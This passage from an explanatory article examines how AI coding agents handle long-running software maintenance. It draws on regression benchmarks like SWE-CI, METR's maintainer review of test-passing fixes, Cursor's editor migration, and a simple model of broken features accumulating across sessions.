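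In the middle of a series, agents needed about 17% fewer turns when they continued in the same codebase than when they attempted the same steps separately, because they already knew the code. They lost this advantage later as they spent more effort on repairs.

The 38% figure is probably out of date. In Cuadron and Gupta's more recent experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed over half of its 20-request series without a failure, or about 97% reliability per request.

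In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents avoided regressions altogether. Their 100 tasks each cover 233 days of a real project's history on average. A later release has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a "programmer" agent carries them out, and the harness then runs the tests.

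Most of the 20 models got through every round without a regression in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. This is a demanding standard, because an agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only about a quarter of the time.

The experiment also made regressions more likely than in ordinary use. The instructions prohibited both agents from running the tests themselves, so the programmer couldn't check its changes before handing them over. An agent that could run the tests might have caught many of these faults within minutes.

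### Rules that no test contains

An agent can learn only some of what existing code has to do by running its tests. Suppose the clinic's site has been running for five years, and every night it saves a file of appointments that the accountant's software reads. An agent tidying the code renames the file's "therapist" column to "staff member", unable to tell from the site's code that another program depends on that name. All the tests pass, but the accountant's software can't find the column the next morning, so no invoices go out.

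Projects also have conventions, such as where to put a new function or how to report an error. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether agents' fixes met maintainers' standards. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 fixes by agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Nearly all the fixes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

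The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests.

One reason was poor code quality, including unnecessary code and failure to follow the project's conventions. But some fixes broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, so the tests had missed ordinary bugs as well as violations of unwritten rules.

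The agents might have done better under normal conditions, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a fix after a reviewer objects. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. However, maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may get more of their work accepted.

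A new project has no maintainers to reject its code and no accountant relying on its files. An agent can therefore avoid these failures without writing better code, because nobody has set standards yet. A comparable study of new projects could ask experienced developers whether they would take over the finished program.

### Cursor's three-week migration

Cursor, which used agents to build a browser, also used them for maintenance. Lin reports that agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's editor from Solid to React, two frameworks for building interfaces, and made about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. In January 2026 the result was passing Cursor's automatic code checks but still needed careful review.

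The agents had far more guidance for the editor than for the browser. The old interface showed what each button and panel should do, and a team of programmers had already written checks for the editor. When Cursor published the browser, the code didn't compile. The results differed partly because Cursor needed a working editor to ship, which mattered more to the company than whether an experimental browser worked.

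Passing the checks doesn't show that the migration worked, because an untested keyboard shortcut could have disappeared without any check failing. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need more than 500 hours just to read the additions, assuming each is one line. The migration made the codebase about 73,000 lines longer, although it was meant to change the framework and keep the editor the same. React may need more code, or the agents may have duplicated some.

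Lin's post doesn't say whether Cursor eventually adopted the new version. It reports that Cursor merged the result of a smaller maintenance job, in which an agent rewrote the video rendering for an upcoming product and made it 25 times faster. Speed is easy to measure, and the old renderer provided a baseline.

### How a new project turns into maintenance

A project that starts from an empty folder turns into maintenance within the same run. In Anthropic's clone of claude.ai, for example, the agent added every feature after the first to existing code. An agent that takes over after a context reset is as unfamiliar with the program as it would be with a stranger's.

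The fresh agent has to respect the decisions in that code, but often nobody has written down the reasons for them. It also has no established tests to rely on, only those that earlier agents wrote.

Small differences in behaviour can persist for a long time in such code. Patel and colleagues had agents build on functions that other agents had rewritten, then examined cases where the rewritten function handled bad input or errors differently from the original. In 86% of the failed follow-up tasks they examined, the agent left the difference in place. A judge model traced the failure directly to that difference in about a fifth of cases.

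The average loss from building on an agent's code was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for restructuring. These losses are small compared with the fall in *SWE-Milestone*, where the series were much longer and agents could carry known test failures from one step to the next.

A simple model shows why repairs matter so much in a long run. Suppose each session breaks the same number of old features on average, and the agent repairs a fixed share of all the broken ones. The number of broken features then levels off at:

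broken features = features broken per session ÷ share repaired per session

If an agent breaks one old feature every five sessions and never repairs any, 40 features will be broken after 200 sessions. If it repairs a tenth of the broken features in each session, the number levels off at about two. But an agent can repair only the faults it notices, so a thorough set of tests can greatly reduce the number of broken features even if the agent breaks them just as often.

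The agent also has to run those tests. In *SWE-Milestone*, GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran any and had the lowest score. The worst results generally came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly with little testing in between. But more testing didn't always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested more than most and still scored well below Claude Opus 4.6.

The one real advantage of a new project is that its design is easy to replace until people start using it. If the clinic's agent finds that its bookings table can't handle group classes, it can delete the table and design a better one without affecting clients. After the site opens, the same change means moving thousands of real appointments without losing any. However, the agent has to recognize the bad design while there is still time to replace it, and several agents in SWE-Marathon ran out of time first.
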